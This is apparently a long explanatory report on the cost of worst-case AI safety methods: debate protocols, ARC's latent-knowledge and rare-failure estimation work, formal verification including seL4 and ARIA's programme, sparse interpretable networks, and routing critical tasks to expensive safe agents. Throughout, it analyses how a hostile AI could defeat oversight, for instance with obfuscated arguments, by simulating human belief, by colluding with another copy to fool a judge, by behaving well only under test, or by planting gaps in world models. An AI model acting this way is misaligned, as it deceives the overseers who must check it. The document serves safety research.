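4. After 20 rounds only one claim is left, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge checks that claim.

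If the final total is wrong, an honest critic that has done the work itself can always pick a half that contains an error. If the total is right, an honest defender can give correct figures in every round, so the last step will be correct whichever halves the critic picks. At one minute per claim, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check all million claims, but the judge needs only a minute to check the last step.

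This saves human labour, not computation. An honest debater still has to work through all million claims.

### When a false argument is cheap

The halving method requires the critic to find out which half is wrong. A dishonest defender can prevent this by choosing an argument with an error that nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

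Suppose the defender claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The defender divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know the argument contains an error. But the critic has to find a factor to show where the error is, and no known algorithm does this efficiently for large numbers. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

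The defender only has to name a few intervals in each round, while the critic may need more computation than anyone has. If the critic instead guesses between two halves for 20 rounds, and only one path leads to the error, its chance of finding the error is about one in a million. Training would then reward the defender for a false answer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also appeared on its own in earlier experiments. The original theory of debate avoided the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computation.

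### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The defender must write out the whole argument in enough detail that a person with enough time could check every step. The critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In most versions the debaters can also question separate copies of each other. The copies can't communicate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

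The table shows how the resources required grow, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the task, S is the memory it needs, and l is the length of a question to a human judge.

| Human judgements | Honest debater's computation | Judge's computation | Number of human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, no questioning of copies | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Always the same, with questioning | T log T | l log T | constant |
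| Variable, with questioning | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the expense example, log T is about 20, so an honest debater needs about 20 times as much computation as the task, up to an unknown constant factor. This multiple grows with the length of the task, though slowly, so the method doesn't meet Christiano's criterion that alignment should take a shrinking share of resources.

K measures how much the result depends on small changes in human judgement. If the probability of each human answer shifts by 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. For a million-step task, the method saves human labour only if K is well below 1,000, because the number of judgements grows with K².

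The constant factors can also be very large. When human judgements vary, the judge settles the disputed step by collecting many answers to the same question. The published protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers, which is about 20 million for K = 1. By the theorem, this number does not grow with task length, and a tighter proof could probably reduce it. But nobody could collect 20 million human answers for every disputed training example.

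The theorems assume that a person could in principle check the complete argument, which may be impossible if a system reaches its conclusions in ways people cannot follow. They also assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are not systematically wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list relaxing these assumptions as open problems.

### Prover-estimator debate

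Writing out the whole argument loses much of the efficiency of the original idea, in which debaters expand only the part they disagree about. The 2025 protocol is designed to recover that efficiency without letting debaters win with obfuscated arguments.

A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover chooses a subclaim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller subclaims. A person judges the subclaims at the last level. The prover's reward grows with the size of the estimator's errors, but only if the prover was right about their direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

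The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the false subclaim. Suppose one subclaim in ten is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error is at most 1 point, so the prover gains very little from its obfuscated argument.

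An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 5 percent chance of error in each study means at most a 20 percent chance that the claim is wrong. By the same definition, an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

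With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A dishonest prover's expected reward is at most this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked. This limit on dishonest provers holds even if their arguments are unstable, but it requires an estimator that may use more computation than the prover.

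The whole debate needs at most a constant times

q × 8^q × n × d³ / η²

calls to a model like the prover, where q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question. A million-step argument with two subclaims per level has 20 levels. Then q × 8^q × d³ is 2 × 64 × 8,000, or about a million, and multiplying by n and dividing by η² makes the result much larger. Unless the unknown constant is tiny, the bound therefore exceeds the million steps that the method was supposed to avoid. The guaranteed saving appears only for much longer arguments, and only if ρ is much smaller than q. With ten subclaims per level, the factor 8^q alone is about a billion. A trained estimator might need far less computation than this bound allows.

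The protocol also reduces performance because it rejects correct arguments that are too unstable. A prover loses if it can justify a good answer only with such an argument. The 2025 paper's original definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

### From theorems to training

To use debate in training, a developer would have the two models play against each other many times. The models would predict human judgements from what they had already learned, and real people would answer only the judge's questions. Under the 2023 proposal, the debate continues after deployment without people, and users can trust the defender's answer if the critic finds no error. If the critic needs about as much computation as the defender, running both roughly doubles the computation, a performance tax of about 100 percent in Leike's terms. Anthropic's latest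 filters add about 1 percent, though they protect against a much narrower danger.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which would avoid the cost of a second model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used competing models because the main theorems about single provers do not hold when a computation depends on human judgement.

These theorems prove that honest strategies can win with a limited amount of computation, but not how much training a model needs to learn such a strategy. That training could be the largest cost for a developer in a race. The 2023 and 2025 papers both have authors at Google DeepMind, but they are theoretical proposals and do not describe how the company trains its models.

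In most experiments on debate, language models have served as both debaters and judges. The 2025 paper summarizes these experiments as showing "some positive signs" of more accurate judgements on standard datasets. But accuracy on questions with known answers is weak evidence of how well debate would work with debaters far more capable than any judge, and it doesn't measure the cost of a full training run.

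The guarantees also depend on the debaters competing. Two copies of a system with its own goals might cooperate to get the judge to accept a bad answer. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* raises the same concern about using one untrusted AI system to monitor another.

Even if debate worked, developers might not use it because of the engineering effort. Before RLHF became standard, some alignment researchers thought this would probably happen to schemes like debate. They pointed out that RLHF was simpler than debate and had been public since 2017, yet most leading systems still didn't use it.

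RLHF did spread, so a slow start doesn't show that developers will never adopt a method. Like RLHF, debate might improve their products. Anthropic warns that good training feedback may become more expensive, since difficult tasks require specialists or costly experiments. A developer that can't tell good answers from bad ones will struggle to train a model for such tasks, so better oversight could increase capability as well as safety. As with RLHF, however, a guarantee against rare deception would add little to this commercial benefit.

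### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tries to extract the information an AI system already has, instead of having a second system argue with it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences, and people watch the room through a camera.

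The system has a predictor, which takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions may protect the diamond, but others may let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations.

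ARC wants to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train the reporter on simple cases in which people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would give perfect answers in those cases:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in the room, for example, the translator checks these positions for the diamond.
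- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It gives wrong answers whenever the video would fool a person.

Training can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if all the labels are correct. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

### The worst-case method and its limit on cost

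ARC studies this problem as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a human simulator. The situation must be consistent and plausible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The builder then has to change the proposal. Christiano and colleagues often assume that the predictor reasons with a simple network of probabilities, because a method that fails in such an easy case is unlikely to be reliable in a messier one.

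A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while an honest reporter's answers vary with what really happened. One proposal was therefore to reward reporters for more variable answers. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that all fit the video. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that ARC had found a counterexample to every strategy it had considered, though such failures might not occur in practice.

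A breaker can also win by showing that a proposal would make the AI uncompetitive. If AI assistants help people understand everything the predictor knows, the assistants might need more computation than the predictor itself, since they would have to explain its reasoning as well as reproduce it. Or suppose a developer limits the predictor to concepts that people understand. If the best predictions require other concepts, a rival without this restriction would have a better predictor.

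ARC therefore wanted to leave the predictor's training unchanged and add the reporter afterwards. It hoped that the reporter would need perhaps 10 percent as much training as the predictor. If a safer reporter needed twice as much, total training would rise only from 110 to 120 percent of the predictor's, whereas any restriction on the predictor could reduce its performance by an unknown amount.

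ARC knew how to build a safe but weaker system by training it to predict human judgements instead of reality. For systems far more capable than people, it had no solution, even one that used very large amounts of compute. A high alignment tax was a reason to reject some proposals, but the general problem did not yet have a working method whose tax could be estimated.

### Estimating rare failures without sampling

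In 2025, ARC adopted a more measurable goal. Its *Competing with sampling* starts with a form of adversarial training, in which a detector flags catastrophic outputs and the developer trains the model to make them less likely. A smarter model might fool the detector, but that is a separate problem. Even with a perfect detector, the developer has to estimate how often the model fails. If it fails on one input in a trillion, testing random inputs will almost never find a failure.

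Knowledge of the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed for the estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results.

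ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such savings are possible very generally. For any type of network, some method should be able to use an explanation of the network's structure to estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of parameters. If the method takes about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, for example, its typical error must be no more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the output.

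The method must also be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, it must deduce behaviour from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic method supports that conclusion only if it can explain why. This matters because a system that works against its developers could behave well on every input they test.

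An explanation is useful only if developers can find it. ARC hopes to find it during training, in time at most proportional to the training time. If the search takes as much computation as training, the alignment tax is 100 percent, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is plausible for society as a whole, but a developer in a close race might disagree. The tax could also be higher, because ARC's requirement allows the search to take any fixed multiple of the training time.

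The effect on the race would depend on the developer's resources. The search for an explanation could run alongside training, so a developer with enough money could buy twice as many processors and lose little time. A developer with a fixed number of processors could use only half of them for training.

### Results so far

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method can beat sampling on very simple networks, namely untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero. ARC's algorithm tracks the averages, variances and more complex statistics of the numbers in each layer without running the network on any input.

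For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC proved that its best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² for a similar error, if ε is small enough. ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, and in some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

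The advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30 percent. If N is 10,000, that probability is one in a million, and 10,000 random samples would miss the event 99 percent of the time.

These savings are in arithmetic operations. In wall-clock time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized them for the hardware. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, which worked but was no better than ordinary training. The algorithms depend on the weights being random and ignore the kind of structure that training creates, so the results do not show how much computation it would take to explain a trained model.

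Earlier work on trained language models was less favourable to methods that avoid sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Importance sampling, which tests inputs more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for this choice, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling needs to find examples of the rare output, which may be impossible if a model avoids it in every test.

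*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, describes the planned use of such estimates. A developer would record structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. The researcher hopes for a "manageable" alignment tax but gives no figure. The essay says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate.

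The essay also explains why ARC wants to observe training instead of examining the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were disguised this way, no practical analysis could detect what it would do in rare cases. A developer would therefore have to use the method, with its overhead, from the start of training rather than add it just before release.

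Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he presents its work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman, which he considers 20 to 30 percent likely. The plan's competitiveness depends on whether explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it through training. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50", and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

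## Formally verified and transparent-by-design systems

Debate and ARC's estimates are meant to work with the kinds of neural networks that developers already train. Formal verification is meant to provide the stronger guarantee of a mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits, but it restricts what developers can build and where they can use it. A related approach is to train networks in a form that people can read.

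### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring together several proposals for proving that AI systems are safe. All of them need three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

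Advocates of formal verification object to relying on tests mainly because testers miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave well only then. A proof covers every input in the world model, and if that model and the specification are right, even a hostile system cannot break the specification.

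The verifier needs to check only the AI system's output, such as a plan or a program, and can block anything that lacks a proof without understanding the system itself. The proposal therefore places no limits on how developers train the system, and they could in principle apply the verifier to Christiano's unaligned benchmark. They would lose competitiveness when the verifier blocks or delays outputs, and on all the tasks for which nobody can write a good world model or specification.

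Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Standard tests and automated attacks are in the lower half. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered.

### A controller for a power grid

Suppose a neural network decides every minute how much electricity each power station should generate.

1. Engineers write a world model of the stations, the lines, the possible demand and weather, and the ways equipment fails.
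2. The grid operator and the regulator agree on a specification, for example that no line ever carries more than its rated load.
3. The developer trains a second network to produce a certificate, a function that gives every state of the grid a score.
4. A verifier checks that the score meets certain conditions in every state.
5. During operation, a monitor compares the real grid with the world model. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

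Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 thesis for a British research programme, describes this combination of controller, monitor and backup. She warns that an ordinary proof may be infeasible for a neural network running a grid, and considers certificates promising because they are much easier to check than to find.

One kind of certificate gives each state of the system a score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who has no advantage and cannot go into debt. If the gambler starts with £1, the chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a grid that starts with a score of 0.001 has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever reaching a dangerous state.

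The costs fall in different places:

| Part | Main cost | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Time of engineers and grid experts | When the grid changes |
| Specification | Agreement on acceptable risks | When rules or priorities change |
| Certificate | Computation to find and check it | When the controller or the world model changes |
| Monitor and backup | A second control system | Throughout operation |
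| Safety margins | Spare capacity for the worst modelled case | Throughout operation |

In Leike's terms, the first three are mainly a development tax and a delay, while the safety margins are a performance tax.

The world model can also be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one decision a minute and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.86 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. Raising it to 99.9 percent for a year would require an ε of about two in a billion. A developer can limit the problem by verifying the system for short periods and renewing the proof, but this adds to the running cost.

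### What it cost to verify seL4

The best-measured precedent comes from ordinary software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and that it verified 7,500 of them. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

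Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the code meets them | 11 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

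The seL4 team expected a second kernel of this kind to take about 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. That is twice the 4 person-years that a standard formula gives for an ordinary kernel of the same size with no assurance. But the team calculated a cost of $362 per line for seL4 and $127 per line for a second kernel, while the industry's rule of thumb for software with a high security certification was $1,000 per line. By these figures, verification was cheaper for a customer who needs high assurance anyway. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post about the project, estimated that verified code cost two to three times as much as low-assurance software, mostly because of manual labour.

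Designing and verifying the kernel also took more than four years, from April 2005 to July 2009. No AI developer with a lead of weeks or months could accept that delay.

Sending a message between two programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, about 21 percent more than the 188 in the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version too, but small gains did not always justify a new proof. The slowdown was larger for urgent hardware signals. The team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, but thought about 60 would be possible if they did not have to verify the kernel.

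Proofs also make a system slower to change. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke many assumptions elsewhere, and repairing the proof took a person-year, 17 percent of the original effort. Frontier developers change their systems constantly, so the work of updating proofs may matter more to them than the work of writing the first one.

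In return, the proof work helped the team find 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that early users had already found. The team still had to assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct.

### What anyone can prove about a neural network

People wrote seL4 as separate steps, each with a known purpose, and designed it to be easy to verify. Neural networks have no such structure. In networks like ARC's MLPs, where a unit is inactive if its total input is negative, an exact proof may have to consider every combination of active and inactive units, and 300 units have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

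Practical verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating a range for each unit instead of exact values. The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes x − x, the answer is always zero, but a simple range calculation allows anything from −2 to 2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer prove a property that is true.

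The largest network that a verifier can handle depends on the property, the range of inputs and the network's structure. Randomized smoothing has no such size limit, but it covers only small changes to an image. Engineers can also prove that some controllers keep a machine within a safe region. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, specifications in this field typically concern a network's inputs and outputs, not the consequences of those outputs in the world.

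Specifying what to prove about a frontier language model is a more basic problem than the model's size. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would first require defining harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation. Proving only that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require reading its beliefs, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

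### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these methods through a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper. It has since changed the plan in three ways.

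In November 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) stopped selecting a team to train specialized AI models for its Safeguarded AI programme. It moved the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected and that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's help.

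ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It had planned to show a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved that assumption.

By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

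ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027. A 2026 funding call invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. According to the programme's current page, ARIA accepts applications at any time, reviews them quarterly and expects to fund only a few.

ARIA stopped expecting developers of the most powerful systems to agree to a gate, which fits the argument that such methods need coordination. But the decision reflects a judgement about politics and the pace of AI. ARIA did not say that verification had proved too expensive, and its decision does not measure what a gate would cost a developer.

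### Whether AI can make proofs cheap

ARIA now relies on AI systems to write most of the proofs. This approach suits a worst-case method because people who use a proof need not trust its author. Finding a proof can take years, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check one. If the checker is correct, even a hostile AI cannot get a false proof accepted.

AI might take over much of the kind of work that seL4 required. In the larger of the two main proof stages, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants, facts about the kernel that must remain true after every operation. An AI system trying to prove an invariant can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether its attempt worked.

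The 2026 evidence for lower costs is still indirect. Ammann cites a test of programming rather than proof, in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She presents cheap verification as the programme's ambition and writes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability to write it. The programme's 2026 funding call asked which security-critical systems teams could verify with current AI, so ARIA was still looking for the answer.

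AI reduces the relative tax of verification only if it speeds up proofs more than programming. In the estimate for a second kernel, programming takes about 2 person-years and the proof 6. If AI cuts the proof to 0.6 person-years and leaves programming unchanged, the total falls from 8 to 2.6. But if AI also speeds up programming tenfold, a verified kernel takes 0.8 person-years and an unverified one 0.2, which is still a fourfold difference. The delay from verification would shrink in either case, which may matter more to a developer whose rivals are weeks behind.

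Critics of formal verification object that the specification and the world model will still take a lot of work to produce and may be wrong. The seL4 figures support only the second concern. The specifications took half a person-year, a small share of the total effort, but they needed about 500 changes during the first proof stage, roughly half of them because of errors in the design or its algorithms. When the team later tried to prove that programs on the kernel could keep their data private from one another, it found several ways for information to leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel had met its original specification, which did not rule out these leaks.

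A kernel is also unusually easy to specify. For open-ended tasks, a capable system may exploit gaps in the specification, as it would with a hand-written reward function. Building world models also takes human effort. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry as it modelled supply chains and looked for uses of AI in them. AI systems can draft such models and specifications, but no proof checker can confirm that a model matches reality or that a specification matches what people want. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the models and specifications, which people must still examine carefully.

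A hostile AI system would look for effects that the world model leaves out. People have already broken into formally verified systems in a similar way, by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. If the AI helped write the world model, it could leave such a gap on purpose.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The second reply is weaker because a planner can succeed by understanding one route well enough, while a guarantee must cover every route. The AI's own model may also be in a form that nobody can read.

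### Networks that people can read

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the networks themselves easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights, the strengths of the connections between units, to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

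For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then removed every unit the model did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, and another records which kind it is. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

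Another circuit tracks whether the current text is inside a nested list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The team therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect the outer list. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Readable circuits can therefore help developers find bad inputs that random tests might miss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

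This helps people check a model but does not guarantee how it behaves. The team studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and used simple tasks it had chosen. Some units had other meanings in other kinds of text. To test a circuit, the team froze the rest of the network at its average values, and it acknowledges that its circuits do not fully pass a stricter test. Dangerous behaviour could lie in an unexamined part of the network, or people could misunderstand a part they had examined. For a worst-case guarantee, developers would still need a specification and a proof, although a readable network might make the proof easier to find.

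Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. By Leike's definition, that is a performance tax of 9,900 to 99,900 percent.

Better software could narrow the gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit into these blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The team expects that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely to reach the frontier. It has also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

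The team therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. It trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal signals into the other's. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest building such a sparse model only for a narrow subject, such as deception. A developer could then keep its competitive model and train a much smaller readable one. But the explanation would be reliable only where the two models work in the same way, and a hostile model might behave differently in exactly the cases the sparse model does not cover.

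### Where such systems could compete

Verified systems can compete where requirements are exact, the product rarely changes and failure is very expensive. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already face strict certification, so their rivals bear similar costs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably block logins without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. ARIA has considered a verified firewall for power and water systems. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks in a US defence programme, including on a helicopter that carries people.

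A verifier can also check code from the most capable AI model available, so the developer doesn't have to weaken the model, and customers get a proof they can use. If AI makes proofs cheap enough, they could become a normal product feature. The guarantee would cover only the properties in the specification, so a hostile model could still hide a harmful function that the specification doesn't rule out.

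Nobody can currently write a complete specification or an accurate world model for the work of general assistants and research agents, which give advice, deal with people and take on new kinds of tasks every day. A developer that released only verified outputs would leave most of this market to rivals, however easy the proofs became to produce. Weight-sparse networks are too expensive even for many narrow uses. They make commercial sense only where the model can be so small that a hundredfold increase in computation hardly matters, and where a customer or regulator will pay to be able to understand how it works.

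## Paying the cost only for some tasks or at some times

In the race models, the alignment tax applies to everything a developer does, for the whole race. But a developer could use a worst-case-robust method only for its most dangerous tasks, or only once its systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Either restriction would lower the total tax, perhaps enough that a developer in a close race could bear it.

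### A high tax on very few tasks

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes reserving very safe and very expensive AI agents for the few tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, and using ordinary agents for everything else. The extra money could pay for more checks while an agent works, or for separate models that developers have tested more heavily or optimized for transparency.

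If an ordinary agent costs 1 unit of computation per task, a safe one costs k units, and a share f of tasks goes to the safe one, the average cost per task is (1 − f) × 1 + f × k, or

1 + f(k − 1)

The table shows how much this adds to the cost of using ordinary agents for everything.

| Share of tasks (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 999% |
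| 10% | 90% | 990% | 9,990% |

Gooen's main example is paying 100 times the usual cost on 0.1 percent of actions, which adds about 10 percent to the total. He also writes more loosely of reserving such agents for less than 1 percent of tasks, but at just under 1 percent they would nearly double the total. Keeping the overhead to 10 percent limits them to about one task in 1,000. Anthropic's two-stage filter can send a larger share of traffic, 5.5 percent, to its second stage because that stage costs only a fraction as much as the model itself.

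The formula also treats all tasks as equally long. Gooen's examples of critical tasks include developing frontier models and moving a large company's database, which take far more work than answering a typical question. If one task in 1,000 is critical but takes 20 times as much computation as the others, critical tasks make up about 2 percent of computation, and the overhead at k = 100 is about 194 percent.

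Extra computation can't fix every weakness of a safe method. A developer might be able to afford weight-sparse networks for a very small number of tasks despite their high overhead, but the networks are unlikely to be capable enough for the hardest ones. Methods that add checks to the most capable model fit the proposal better. For example, if debate roughly doubles the cost of running a model, using it for a tenth of the model's tasks would raise the total cost by about 10 percent.

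Whether the 10 percent average matters depends on who pays. Gooen expects a market for very reliable agents, since customers would choose them for some of their most important work. But a customer comparing prices for one critical job sees a hundredfold difference. The average matters to a developer that uses AI for its own work or spreads the cost over all its customers.

Gooen also suggests a rule that only vetted agents, perhaps approved by a government, may carry out certain steps in AI development. This would require coordination, but competitors might agree to it more easily than to a rule covering everything they do.

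### Finding the critical tasks

In the discussion *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, one reader asked what measure would define the top few percent of tasks, and pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that those classifiers mainly block openly hazardous questions, such as how to make a bomb, whereas the proposal concerns work on important systems, such as a database for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone therefore has to judge what a task could lead to, which is harder than recognizing its topic.

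McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes, similar to the one in Anthropic's filter, to recognize conversations in which an AI system's output could have serious consequences. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of low-stakes conversations triggered a false alarm, the best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor detected 55 percent.

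Suppose one task in 1,000 is critical and a developer uses such a probe to choose tasks for an agent with k = 100. The probe sends about 1.04 percent of all tasks to the safe agent, almost all of them false alarms. The overhead is about 103 percent, and more than half of the critical tasks still go to ordinary agents. A lower threshold would catch more critical tasks but send even more harmless ones to the safe agent. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter. A second check that uses little compute could remove many false alarms, but it would have to remove nearly all of them while keeping the critical tasks.

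Catastrophic tasks may be easier to recognize than the much broader category in their experiment, which included medical and investment advice. But the team removed ambiguous conversations from the test, which a developer can't do with real customers. The probe also made simple mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency", and gave a harmful request a lower score when it followed a request to plan a trip to Barcelona.

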